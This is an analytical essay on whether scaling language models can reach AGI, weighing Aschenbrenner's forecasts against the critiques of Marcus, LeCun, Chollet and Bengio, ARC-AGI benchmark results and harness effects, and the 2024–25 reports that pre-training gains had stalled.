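Aschenbrenner has a better argument than extrapolating the trend in test scores. He once doubted that AGI would come soon, because nothing seemed special about this decade. He changed his mind when he spread his uncertainty over orders of magnitude of compute instead of years. Suppose someone knows only that AGI will need up to 20 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-4, and considers each order equally likely. If the industry gets through five of them in four years, the chance of reaching AGI in that time is 25 per cent.

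They do have to assume that some amount of compute is enough. If the same person gives a 40 per cent chance that current methods can't produce AGI at any scale, the 25 per cent falls to 15. Much of the disagreement between optimists and critics is about how high that 40 per cent should be. Past successes should lower it, but they are mainly evidence about abilities similar to the ones models have already gained.

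### Automating the search for what is missing

Some supporters defend a third claim, distinct from the narrow and broad ones. They accept that AGI may need new ideas, but argue that current methods only have to produce a system that can find them. Aschenbrenner wrote that once models can automate AI research, "that's enough". He thought millions of automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less and would remove any remaining obstacles.

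This requires less of current methods, since a system could be poor at most jobs as long as it was good at one. AI research is also a promising job to start with, because much of it is writing code and running experiments that produce a score. But if current systems can't have original ideas, or can't learn from a handful of examples, an automated researcher built from them may be unable to discover how to fix that. The experiments would also take compute, which even the richest companies are short of. Companies have begun to measure how much of their research AI does, and those measurements test this claim better than exam scores do.

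If automated researchers discovered a new kind of system that achieved AGI, critics would be right that language models never become AGI themselves, but the money spent on scaling those models would still have led to it.

### Could any result refute it?

The broad claim is hard to test partly because "scaling" now means more than it did. In 2020 it meant training larger models on more text. It now also covers reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, tools and synthetic data. *AGI, ASI, A*I* argues that if researchers had said three years earlier that they needed nothing else, they would have had no reasoning models. The narrow claim would then have looked much worse than it does now, when people have forgotten how narrow it was.

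Supporters can answer that "scaling" never meant only pre-training. Sutton cares whether a method is general and keeps improving with more compute. Reinforcement learning on problems that a program can grade meets that standard, unlike hand-written rules for algebra. Branwen had already imagined in 2020 a much larger model that took in video and images as well as text, at the centre of an agent trained on thousands of tasks. In 2025 he added a note saying this was roughly what had happened.

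That is a fair answer, but it defends a strategy, and "prefer methods that improve with compute" could always be good advice whether or not the methods of 2026 are enough. To make a testable claim, supporters have to name an ability and a date, and Aschenbrenner did both. He also listed ways his forecast could fail: the shortage of text could be too hard to overcome, or unhobbling could produce expert chatbots but never colleagues. He argued that the rapid growth can't outlast the early 2030s, because nobody could go far beyond a computing cluster costing $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AGI hasn't arrived in five to ten years, he wrote, "it might be a long way out". Like Pesenti, he expects cost to limit scaling, but he puts the limit at least a hundred times higher.

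### Changes of mind

Several prominent supporters of scaling have qualified their views since 2024, and critics often cite them as converts. Most conceded less than that.

Aschenbrenner's chapter opens with Ilya Sutskever's saying from around 2015, "The models, they just want to learn." In December 2024 Sutskever told the NeurIPS conference that pre-training as the field knew it "will unquestionably end", because "we have but one internet", as CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training* records. He was talking about only one method, and in the same talk he predicted that AI would become superintelligent, with systems that act as agents and reason, according to a summary titled *Ilya Sutskever full talk at NeurIPS 2024 Vancouver* (2024).

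By November 2025 his doubts covered more than pre-training. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said current work would "go some distance and then peter out". He thought the basic problem was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He wouldn't describe the growing use of reinforcement learning as scaling, and asked whether a new way of training was scaling or "just using your resources".

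Sutskever softened this three days after the interview appeared. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports that he wrote on X that current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. He still expects a system that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years. He has an interest in the matter too, since his company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion to pursue a different approach with less compute than its rivals.

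Sutton, by contrast, hasn't changed his mind. Many people used *The Bitter Lesson* to justify larger language models, but he ended it by calling for agents that can discover things for themselves rather than simply contain what people have discovered. In September 2025, in Patel's *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, he called it "an interesting question" whether language models were a case of the bitter lesson. They use massive computation, he said, but they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, just as earlier methods built on human knowledge were overtaken in the cases his essay describes.

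Patel asked why developers couldn't begin with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton agreed that this is possible in principle, but said that researchers who start from human knowledge have always become locked into it. His historical cases partly support this, though AlphaGo fits less well because, as Aschenbrenner points out, it learned first from games between human experts and only then by playing itself. Patel later replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expects language models to reach AGI first and then build the kind of successors Sutton wants.

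The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long argued that scaling won't lead to AGI, reports that OpenAI chief Sam Altman has changed his mind about scaling. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes Altman as saying in March 2026, "I bet there is another new architecture to find". Altman thought it would be as big an improvement as transformers were over LSTMs, the older networks they replaced. Marcus contrasts this with Altman's claim 14 months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

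The quotation doesn't support the headline. Altman said that a better architecture probably exists and that he would look for it. He didn't say that AGI is impossible without it. The optimistic end of Aschenbrenner's forecast already included breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer, and he equated one with roughly a tenfold gain in compute. By Marcus's own account, Altman was also talking about finding the architecture with AI's help. Altman's remark counts against the narrow claim, but it is consistent with the idea that current models will help invent their replacements.

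Marcus also says that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, is "no longer on board". *AGI, ASI, A*I* quotes Hassabis as saying that "50% of our effort is on scaling". But this is close to the position Branwen attributed to DeepMind in 2020, when he complained that its researchers didn't believe in the scaling hypothesis.

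## What do critics say scale cannot supply?

Supporters of scaling expect the missing abilities to come with size, as earlier ones did. Four well-known researchers have each named something they thought neural networks would not gain from size alone. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus named reliable abstraction, and Yann LeCun named an understanding of the physical world. François Chollet, who wrote a popular software library for neural networks, named the ability to learn an unfamiliar task quickly, and Yoshua Bengio named deliberate reasoning. None of them thinks neural networks are useless, and LeCun and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for helping to develop them. By late 2026, models could do many of the things the four had given as examples of what was missing, but usually because developers had changed more than the models' size.

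How much that counts against the critics depends on what they claimed. If they meant that a network of this kind could not do the task with any amount of data and compute, a single working system refutes them. If they meant that nobody could afford the scale required, their claim still stands when researchers succeed by a new method. If they meant only that nobody has managed it yet, they may be right, but that is weak evidence about what will happen next year.

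### Marcus and the odd numbers

In January 2018, 18 months before Pesenti's July 2019 conference talk, Marcus asked whether deep learning was approaching a wall. *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) listed ten weaknesses and traced many of them to one cause: a network does well on cases that resemble its training examples and badly on cases outside their range.

His simplest evidence was an experiment from 1997. He trained small networks to output the same number they were given, using only even numbers. The numbers were in binary, with a separate input and output for each digit. The networks then copied other even numbers correctly but failed on all the odd ones. Given 15, which is 1111 in binary, a network produced 14, which is 1110. Even numbers all end in 0 in binary, so the networks could get the last digit right in training by always outputting 0, and they never learned to copy it. Adding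 units or layers did not help. A person who saw the same examples would conclude that the rule was to copy any number.

People can also learn a rule from a definition. Marcus invented the word "schmister" for a sister over 10 but under 21. Anyone who reads that definition can say at once whether they have a schmister, but Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction this way. He also cited tests of 16 systems that answered questions about a passage of text. When researchers inserted one irrelevant sentence into the passage, average accuracy fell from 75 to 36 per cent.

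His remedy was to combine neural networks with symbols. He explained in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) that a symbol is a code that stands for something, and that a program manipulates symbols when it applies the same operation to whatever value a variable holds. A program given x = y + 2 and y = 12 can work out that x is 14, and it can do the same with numbers it has never been given before. As evidence, he pointed to a 2021 contest in NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon every time, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry three to one.

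Marcus objected that OpenAI's scaling laws measured how well a model predicts words, which is not the same as comprehension, and that they were observations that might stop holding, unlike a law of physics. He had also found GPT-3 unreliable on everyday questions. When he and a colleague described someone pouring a spoonful of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, GPT-3 continued the story with the person drinking it and dying.

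### What later models did to the argument

Much of Marcus's evidence is out of date. In 2020 OpenAI gave GPT-3 definitions of invented words and asked it to use them in sentences, which it did well. Current chatbots also handle Marcus's schmister and fruit juice examples without trouble. GPT-3 could learn from definitions mainly because it was larger and was trained on more text than earlier models, so its success with invented words favours the scaling hypothesis.

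Marcus argued that deep learning needed too much data to be a practical route to general intelligence, and that researchers should therefore look elsewhere. He accepted that it might succeed in principle, writing that with infinite data and computing power "there might be little need for any other technique". Nine of his ten headings contain the words "thus far".

It is also hard to tell whether the weakness he found is gone. Few everyday cases are unlike anything in the training data of a model trained on much of the internet. Such a model could handle nearly all everyday cases and still fail as badly as the small copying networks on a truly new one.

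### Do models that write code prove him right?

Marcus counted AlphaGo as a hybrid because DeepMind had combined a neural network with a conventional search through possible moves. By that standard, a language model that writes a program and runs it on a computer is also a hybrid.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe Schema, software that helps a language model play ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games whose rules players have to discover for themselves. Schema has the model write down the rules of a game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. They report that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95 per cent on the public games with Schema, compared with 13 per cent in the ordinary test. The result is unverified, and the team used more reasoning to rerun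 any game that scored below 80, then kept the better score. Even so, only a very large correction would erase the 82-point gain.

This supports Marcus's view that networks and symbols work better together, but not his view of where the symbols should come from, because nobody gave Schema the rules of each game. The network wrote them after learning from examples how to write programs.

A model with no computer to run its programs is a harder case for Marcus. When GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, played the same games without one, it kept notes in its own algebraic shorthand. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reproduces some of them, including a plan for lengthening and shortening coloured parts of a mechanism in a set order. Marcus distinguishes having symbols from processing them algebraically. Astra's notes are certainly symbols, and a neural network processed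 them well enough to finish many of the games.

He could answer that this confirms how much intelligence depends on symbols, and it may. But he argued against scaling on the grounds that networks do not learn such procedures from examples. If they can, developers have less reason to build the procedures in.

*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a stricter version of the argument, which survives. It argues that even when a network behaves systematically, nothing in its design requires it to, so each improvement is a patch. This is a fair point about guarantees. A calculator adds long numbers correctly because of how it works, whereas a network's accuracy on long additions has to be tested. But a system without guarantees can still be very capable, as people are. The paper also cites the persistent difficulty of the ARC puzzles,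 but that evidence weakened considerably within months.

### LeCun and the accumulation of errors

LeCun, who calls language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence, has two separate arguments for that view. The first concerns how they generate text, one token at a time, with each choice based on the text so far. In talks in 2023, he assumed that every token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable ones. If e is 1 per cent, the step formula discussed earlier, with a token as the step, gives a 500-token answer only a 0.7 per cent chance of being acceptable. LeCun concluded that fixing this would require a major redesign.

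The formula assumes that the chance of an error is the same at every token. It isn't, and for simple models the truth is worse than LeCun supposed, because Sinha and colleagues found that earlier mistakes lead to more mistakes. But it also assumes that a model that has gone wrong can never recover. Suppose instead that at each step after a mistake the model has a probability c of noticing and getting back on track. In a long answer, the share of the time it spends on the right track settles at

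c / (c + e)

With e at 1 per cent and c at 20 per cent, that is about 95 per cent, and it stays there however long the answer gets. This calculation is also simplified, but it shows that LeCun's conclusion depends on c being zero.

For many tasks, the chance of correcting a mistake is well above zero. Models trained to reason before answering often write a wrong step, then check and replace it. Outside feedback can also reveal a mistake, as when a program crashes or an object in a game moves the wrong way. Schema relies on this feedback, since the language model rewrites its program whenever a prediction is false. In one of Astra's games, it was still keeping track of its position at frame 708.

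LeCun's argument still largely holds for tasks where nothing reveals a mistake. When a program fails its tests, a model can use the result to try again, but there is no such signal when a legal opinion has a wrong assumption in its second paragraph. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, describes a similar limit. It finds that reasoning models can automate work in fields where they have extensive knowledge and exact feedback shows whether an answer is correct.

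### A child's eyes and a library

LeCun's other argument is that text contains too little about the physical world. He compares a language model's training data with what a four-year-old has seen. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and each of the roughly two million fibres in the optic nerves carries about one byte per second. That gives

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10^14 bytes

which is about as much as all the text that goes into a large language model, and a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read that text. He concludes that text alone will never produce intelligence at the human level.

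Counting bytes is a crude way to compare the two, because each moment of vision is almost identical to the last and most of the child's bytes are repeats. LeCun replies that repetition is useful, because a system can learn only from patterns that recur. But children who are blind from birth receive almost none of these data and still learn to reason well. The leading models also now train on images as well as text, so an argument against training on text alone no longer applies to them.

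LeCun also underestimated what text contains. In 2022 he gave the example of an object resting on a table when someone pushes the table. He said nobody writes down that the object moves too, so even a distant successor of GPT-3 would not learn it from text. A year later, GPT-4 could answer such questions. But answering questions about objects is very different from handling them, and machines are still much worse at carrying a full cup across a room than at conversation.

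LeCun's alternative is a system that learns to predict what will happen in the world. Predicting every pixel of a video would be hopeless, since nobody can foresee how each leaf on a tree will move. His design, which he calls a joint embedding predictive architecture, turns a scene into a summary that can leave out such details, then predicts the summary of what comes next. A robot can use these predictions to choose the action that should bring it closest to its goal.

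Meta published a system of this kind, V-JEPA 2, in June 2025, while LeCun still worked there. It learned from more than a million hours of video, followed by only 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms in unfamiliar surroundings used it to pick up and place objects they had not handled before, and Meta reported success in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. That is impressive for so little robot data. But Google and others have made robots do similar things by extending language models that can read images, so the result doesn't show that language models are a dead end.

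LeCun left Meta and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that develops such world models. If the company built a cheaper or more dexterous robot, that would show his method is more efficient. To support his stronger claim, the company would need to build something that extended language models fail to match even with far more data and compute.

Marcus doesn't think prediction is the answer either. He wrote in 2018 that learning from video was useful, but that the resulting systems would still need a lot of data and lack explicit variables. The critics disagree about what is missing.

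### Chollet's definition

Chollet's objection begins with the meaning of the word "intelligence". In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which he published while working at Google, he separated skill from the ability to acquire it. A developer can produce almost any level of skill at a known task, such as chess, by supplying enough training data or building in enough knowledge. The resulting score therefore says little about intelligence. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new tasks. Leaving out several refinements, each task contributes

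generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

to the total. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has met. Priors are the knowledge it starts with, and experience is the practice it gets. If two systems do equally well on the same hard task, the one that needed less preparation is the more intelligent.

On this definition, making a model larger and giving it more text increases both parts of the fraction, because the model can do more but has also had more preparation. Chollet predicted that such a model would still do badly on simple tasks unlike anything it had seen.

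To test that, he created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 cells on a side. In one puzzle, the first grid of each pair has green lines on a black background, and the second is identical except that any black area completely enclosed by green is yellow. The solver then receives a new first grid and has to produce the matching second grid, with every cell correct.

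Most people see the rule within a minute. They need only basic notions such as "inside" and "outside", not factual knowledge. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the solutions to others does not help much.

### From zero to a near-perfect score

For five years, no AI system did well on ARC-AGI-1. In the first contest, in 2020, the winning program solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. GPT-3 scored zero, and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, scored about 5 per cent. Pre-training had grown enormously between those two models, so the small gain was strong evidence for Chollet against the narrow claim that larger versions of the same models are enough. It still is, because according to *ARC-AGI-3*, models that answer without reasoning first were still doing poorly on these puzzles in March 2026.

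Scores had stalled until two other methods raised them in 2024. Contestants reached 53.5 per cent with test-time training, in which a network trains briefly on the examples in a puzzle before solving it. In December, an early version of o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, scored 76 per cent, and 88 per cent with far more inference compute.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet had co-founded to run the contests, released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. These combine several rules or apply them in sequence, and people take about five minutes on each instead of 30 seconds. The best entry in that year's contest solved 24 per cent. ARC-AGI-3 followed a year later with games instead of fixed puzzles. The table compares early scores on the three tests with those of Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model from July 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable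 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports the Opus 5 scores.

| Test | Released | Early score | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (best contest entry, 2025) | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 30.2% |

In ARC-AGI-3, a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a few possible actions. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The player has to experiment, work out what counts as winning, and get through a series of levels that build on one another.

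The score depends on how many actions the model takes. For each completed level, the foundation divides the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result. If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model gets 25 per cent for that level. If the model needs 100, it gets 1 per cent, so a model that relies on blind trial and error scores almost nothing. Later levels count for more.

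The foundation says that people can solve all the games, though a typical person doesn't finish every one. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it.

Scores rose slowly at first and then very fast. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5, 1.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out three months after GPT-5.5. Opus 5 quadrupled Sol's score in the same month. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on how ARC Prize ran the test.

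### Why one model has two scores

A model needs software, often called a harness, to show it the game and pass on its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company. It discards the model's reasoning after each turn and keeps only the notes the model wrote. The alternative, called the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI offers to its customers. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long.

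ARC Prize ran Astra both ways, with different limits on how much it reasoned:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. Much of what held Astra back in the standard test was therefore the loss of its earlier thinking, not an inability to work out the rules. A person would also play worse if they kept only a page of notes between moves and forgot everything else.

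The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, although the second figure came from the standard harness. That comparison greatly exaggerates the improvement, since Astra's like-for-like score is 62.7. But the headline attributes too much of the result to the harness, because the adapter contains no knowledge of the games.

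The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's view that general settings open to every customer are fair, but software made for the test is not. The foundation had good reason to distrust such software. One research team's harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1 per cent on one game, but on another the model scored zero with or without the harness.

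OpenAI had already raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 38.3 per cent by changing two general settings. That score probably comes from the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones used for the model's official score of 7.8 per cent and for Opus 5's 30.2 per cent, which OpenAI claimed to have beaten. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a threefold rise, and 38.3 is about three times the 13 per cent that the model scored on the public games. The Decoder compares 38.3 with the official 7.8 instead, which would make the rise fivefold.

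### Learning or practice?

Sceptics can use Chollet's definition to discount all these scores, because the models may have been trained on similar puzzles. A company can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful ones, millions of times. *ARC-AGI-3* presents evidence that something like this happened with the first two tests. When Google's Gemini 3 worked on a puzzle, its reasoning used ARC's colour code, in which 3 means green and 6 means magenta, although its instructions had mentioned neither the code nor the test.

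Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format was public and hasn't explained why the model's score jumped. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, the model improved much less over its predecessor. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show how Anthropic trained the model.

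Astra came out even later, so the same doubt applies to it. But practice can't fully explain either model's score, because the foundation designed the hidden games to differ from the public ones. Practice on similar games lowers the intelligence that a given score demonstrates under the definition, but not to zero.

ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone. In the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels. The organisation says it had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after models could finish the games. But ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games are small, their rules never change and each has a fixed goal, unlike most problems outside a computer.

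The number of actions is only one measure of efficiency. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 hidden games, or about $340 a game, while the human testers cost about $13 for each game they tried. The remaining gap is therefore partly one of price, and prices usually fall. The gap in experience is harder to measure, because a person starts with years of seeing and handling things, while Astra starts with an enormous quantity of text.

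Other critics question whether any such test could settle the matter. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the ARC tests may measure only skill at one class of puzzle. This possibility is a reason for caution in interpreting both the models' earlier failures on the tests and their current success.

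### Bengio's missing half

In December 2019, the month of Pesenti's interview, Bengio told the NeurIPS conference that deep learning had mastered only one of the two kinds of thinking described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. It had mastered System 1, which is fast and intuitive, like recognising a face, but not System 2, which is slow and deliberate, like planning a journey through a strange city. Bengio argued that larger networks and more data would not be enough to produce System 2 thinking, and that researchers needed to design networks that could reason about causes and recombine learned knowledge in new situations.

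This resembles the criticism from Marcus, but Bengio disagreed with him about the solution. Marcus wanted to combine deep learning with older symbolic methods, whereas Bengio thought deep learning itself should acquire deliberate reasoning, so he was asking for a better method rather than predicting a limit to neural networks.

In 2023, Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* agreed with sceptics that AI was "missing fundamental pieces", but considered it quite possible that existing proposals for System 2 would bring radical improvements within a few years. OpenAI released its first reasoning model the following year. In September 2025, Bengio's slides for a European conference on financial risk, *The future of AI* (2025), still listed reasoning among the main gaps, with "some incoherences" but "outstanding progress over past year". They also listed planning as a gap.

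Reasoning models behave as Bengio hoped in one respect, since they work through a problem in steps before answering. Developers achieved this by keeping the transformer, letting it write out its reasoning, and rewarding it for correct answers. Bengio was right that pre-training alone would leave something out, but the solution was simpler than the one he had proposed.

In *‘We could hit a wall’*, an article for *The Guardian*, Milmo (2026) quotes him as seeing "a clear possibility" of a wall, caused by "some difficulty that we don't foresee right now", but also as calling a stall "an unlikely scenario". He said he expected progress to continue, and he could no longer name a missing ability that he thought would stop it. A month later, according to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), he was stressing how uneven AI's abilities are and warning that systems with serious weaknesses might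 already be dangerous.

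## Did gains from larger pre-training stall in 2024 and 2025?

In November 2024 three news organisations reported that new, larger models at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had improved less than the companies hoped for the money they spent. But most of the sources were anonymous, and the models released over the next year didn't test the claim well, because few of the best ones used much more compute than GPT-4. GPT-4.5 did use much more, and it seems to have improved about as much as earlier trends suggested. That wasn't enough for OpenAI or its customers, because they could get larger improvements from other methods for less money.

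### Who the sources were

The first report was The Information's *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of ‘GPT’ AI Improvements Slows*, about Orion, the model OpenAI was preparing as the successor to GPT-4. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, The Information's sources said that Orion improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. It was better with language but not reliably better at programming. OpenAI's researchers partly blamed a shortage of good text. They had trained Orion on some text written by older models, and one employee worried that it would resemble them.

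Bloomberg followed with an article that NDTV republished as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*. Two people said Orion had missed OpenAI's target and did badly on coding questions unlike those in its training. Three said the next version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations. Two more described trouble with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus, and one of them said it beat the older Opus, but by less than it should have given its size and cost.

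*OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024), a Reuters article, cited three people on delays and disappointing results at the major laboratories. Ilya Sutskever, who by then ran a rival company, was the only person it named as saying that gains from pre-training had levelled off.

Bloomberg and Reuters therefore had at most ten anonymous sources between them, and some people may have talked to both. The sources did know the companies' plans. One told Bloomberg that OpenAI was unlikely to release Orion before early 2025, and the company released it that February as GPT-4.5. Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus.

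Their judgement of the models is harder to check because the companies never published the targets the models missed. Neither Bloomberg nor Reuters reported that the loss had stopped falling at the rate the scaling laws predict, and a model can match that prediction but still fall short of its developer's expectations.

### A fifth of the way through

OpenAI's Orion model reached GPT-4's level after only 20 per cent of its training. Dataconomy's *OpenAI Orion is facing scaling challenges* (2024) concluded that the other 80 per cent was unlikely to add much, because models improve fastest early in training.

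The formula from Hoffmann's team gives a way to check this. Suppose OpenAI gave Orion ten times GPT-4's compute and divided the increase evenly, so that Orion had 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much text. After a fifth of its training, Orion would have trained on only 63 per cent as much text as GPT-4 did in total, but its larger size would make up for that. According to the formula, Orion should have matched GPT-4 after 13 to 19 per cent of its training, depending on whether one uses the 2024 constants or the original ones.

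So Orion's progress was about what the formula predicts. The calculation is rough, because a model partway through training does slightly worse than the formula suggests and OpenAI's methods had probably improved since GPT-4. Even so, Dataconomy's conclusion doesn't follow, because if Orion matched GPT-4 after 20 per cent of its training, its whole lead over GPT-4 had to come from the remaining 80 per cent.

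### The denials

Sam Altman responded to the reports by posting "there is no wall". TIME's *Is AI progress slowing down?* describes the post as a reply to Gary Marcus, who had claimed that his predictions of diminishing returns were right. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also dismissed the idea of a wall, according to The Economist's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang dismisses fears that AI has hit a wall*. Dario Amodei was more careful. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* quotes him as saying that he saw no evidence of "leveling off" but that progress "could stop at any time".

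All three men ran companies that would lose heavily if investors stopped believing in scaling. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, had the same interest but conceded more. He wrote that the reports of a wall were true "in a very narrow sense", because larger models were gaining less on hard tests than their predecessors had (quoted in Willison, 2024). But he added that scaling was continuing, because companies could now also use compute on a model after training it.

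Clark's concession is better evidence than Altman's denial because it went against his company's interest. It also suggests that the two sides were mostly talking about different things. The anonymous employees were disappointed with larger pre-training runs, while the executives were defending the progress of AI as a whole. Newcomer's *Our Biggest Takeaways from Cerebral Valley* reports that a speaker at a technology conference that month made the same distinction, saying that training on huge amounts of internet text had "genuinely hit a wall" but AI had not.

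Many commentators then overcorrected and decided that larger models had no future. AI as Normal Technology's *Is AI progress slowing down?* called this premature. It also criticised industry leaders for changing their position so quickly, and argued that the reversal was a reason not to trust their forecasts.

### What GPT-4.5 could do

Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company had been "aiming for another 10x jump" with GPT-4.5. No single cluster of machines was large enough, so OpenAI spread the training over several. It charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which were 15 and 10 times the launch prices of GPT-4o, its standard model.

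At launch, OpenAI compared GPT-4.5's scores with those of GPT-4o and o3-mini, a far cheaper model it had trained to reason before answering. Later models have beaten all of these scores.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

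GPT-4.5 also correctly answered 62.5 per cent of the short factual questions in a test called SimpleQA, compared with 38.2 per cent for GPT-4o. These are large gains, and a bigger network trained on more text should store more facts. But the cheap model was much better at mathematics and programming, and programming was where OpenAI was under most pressure. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the newsletter Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and saw this as "a big disaster". OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for developers in July 2025.

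### What a tenfold increase should buy

Under Hoffmann's formula, ten times the compute removes about 30 per cent of a model's avoidable loss, meaning the loss above the formula's minimum. A hundred times the compute removes 50 to 56 per cent. OpenAI had used around 100 times more compute for each whole-numbered GPT than for the one before, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). GPT-4.5 was only a tenfold increase over GPT-4, so the formula gave no reason to expect it to feel like as large an improvement as the move from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

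It is harder to say how much difference users should have noticed, because even test scores are difficult to predict. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed existing data on how well small models' scores predict those of larger models, and found predictable scaling in only 39 per cent of cases.

In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow tried to predict GPT-4.5's scores from the trend across Meta's Llama 3 models. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months in 2024, with between 1 and 405 billion parameters. Methods had little time to improve between releases, so most of the difference in the models' scores should come from compute. tmychow extended that relationship from GPT-4 to a model with ten times the compute, and GPT-4.5 matched or slightly beat the resulting prediction.

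That is decent evidence that the gains hadn't disappeared, but the test was easy to pass. Meta had trained the two smallest Llama models partly on the outputs of larger ones. This made them better than their compute alone would suggest, so the trend looks flatter and is easier to match. The prediction also leaves out improvements in methods. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, as Greg Brockman recalls in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, and Orion finished its first round in September 2024. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, two years of better methods should have helped almost as much as the extra compute, and GPT-4.5 should have scored well above the trend line.

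### GPT-5 was probably a smaller training run

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people treated it as the real test of scaling. One forum poster, in *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, had expected a jump as big as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and didn't see one. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, summed up the view of the testers he trusted as "meh". One of them, the mathematician Daniel Litt, noticed no improvement in mathematical work.

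But GPT-5 doesn't show what a larger pre-training run would have achieved, because OpenAI probably didn't do one for it. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT to use less than its predecessor. The estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute was rising, and much of it went to experiments.

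Epoch AI's explanation is that pre-training had come to offer less for the money than post-training, the stages that follow it. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. New ways of training models to reason then made post-training so effective that a developer could cut pre-training tenfold and still get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

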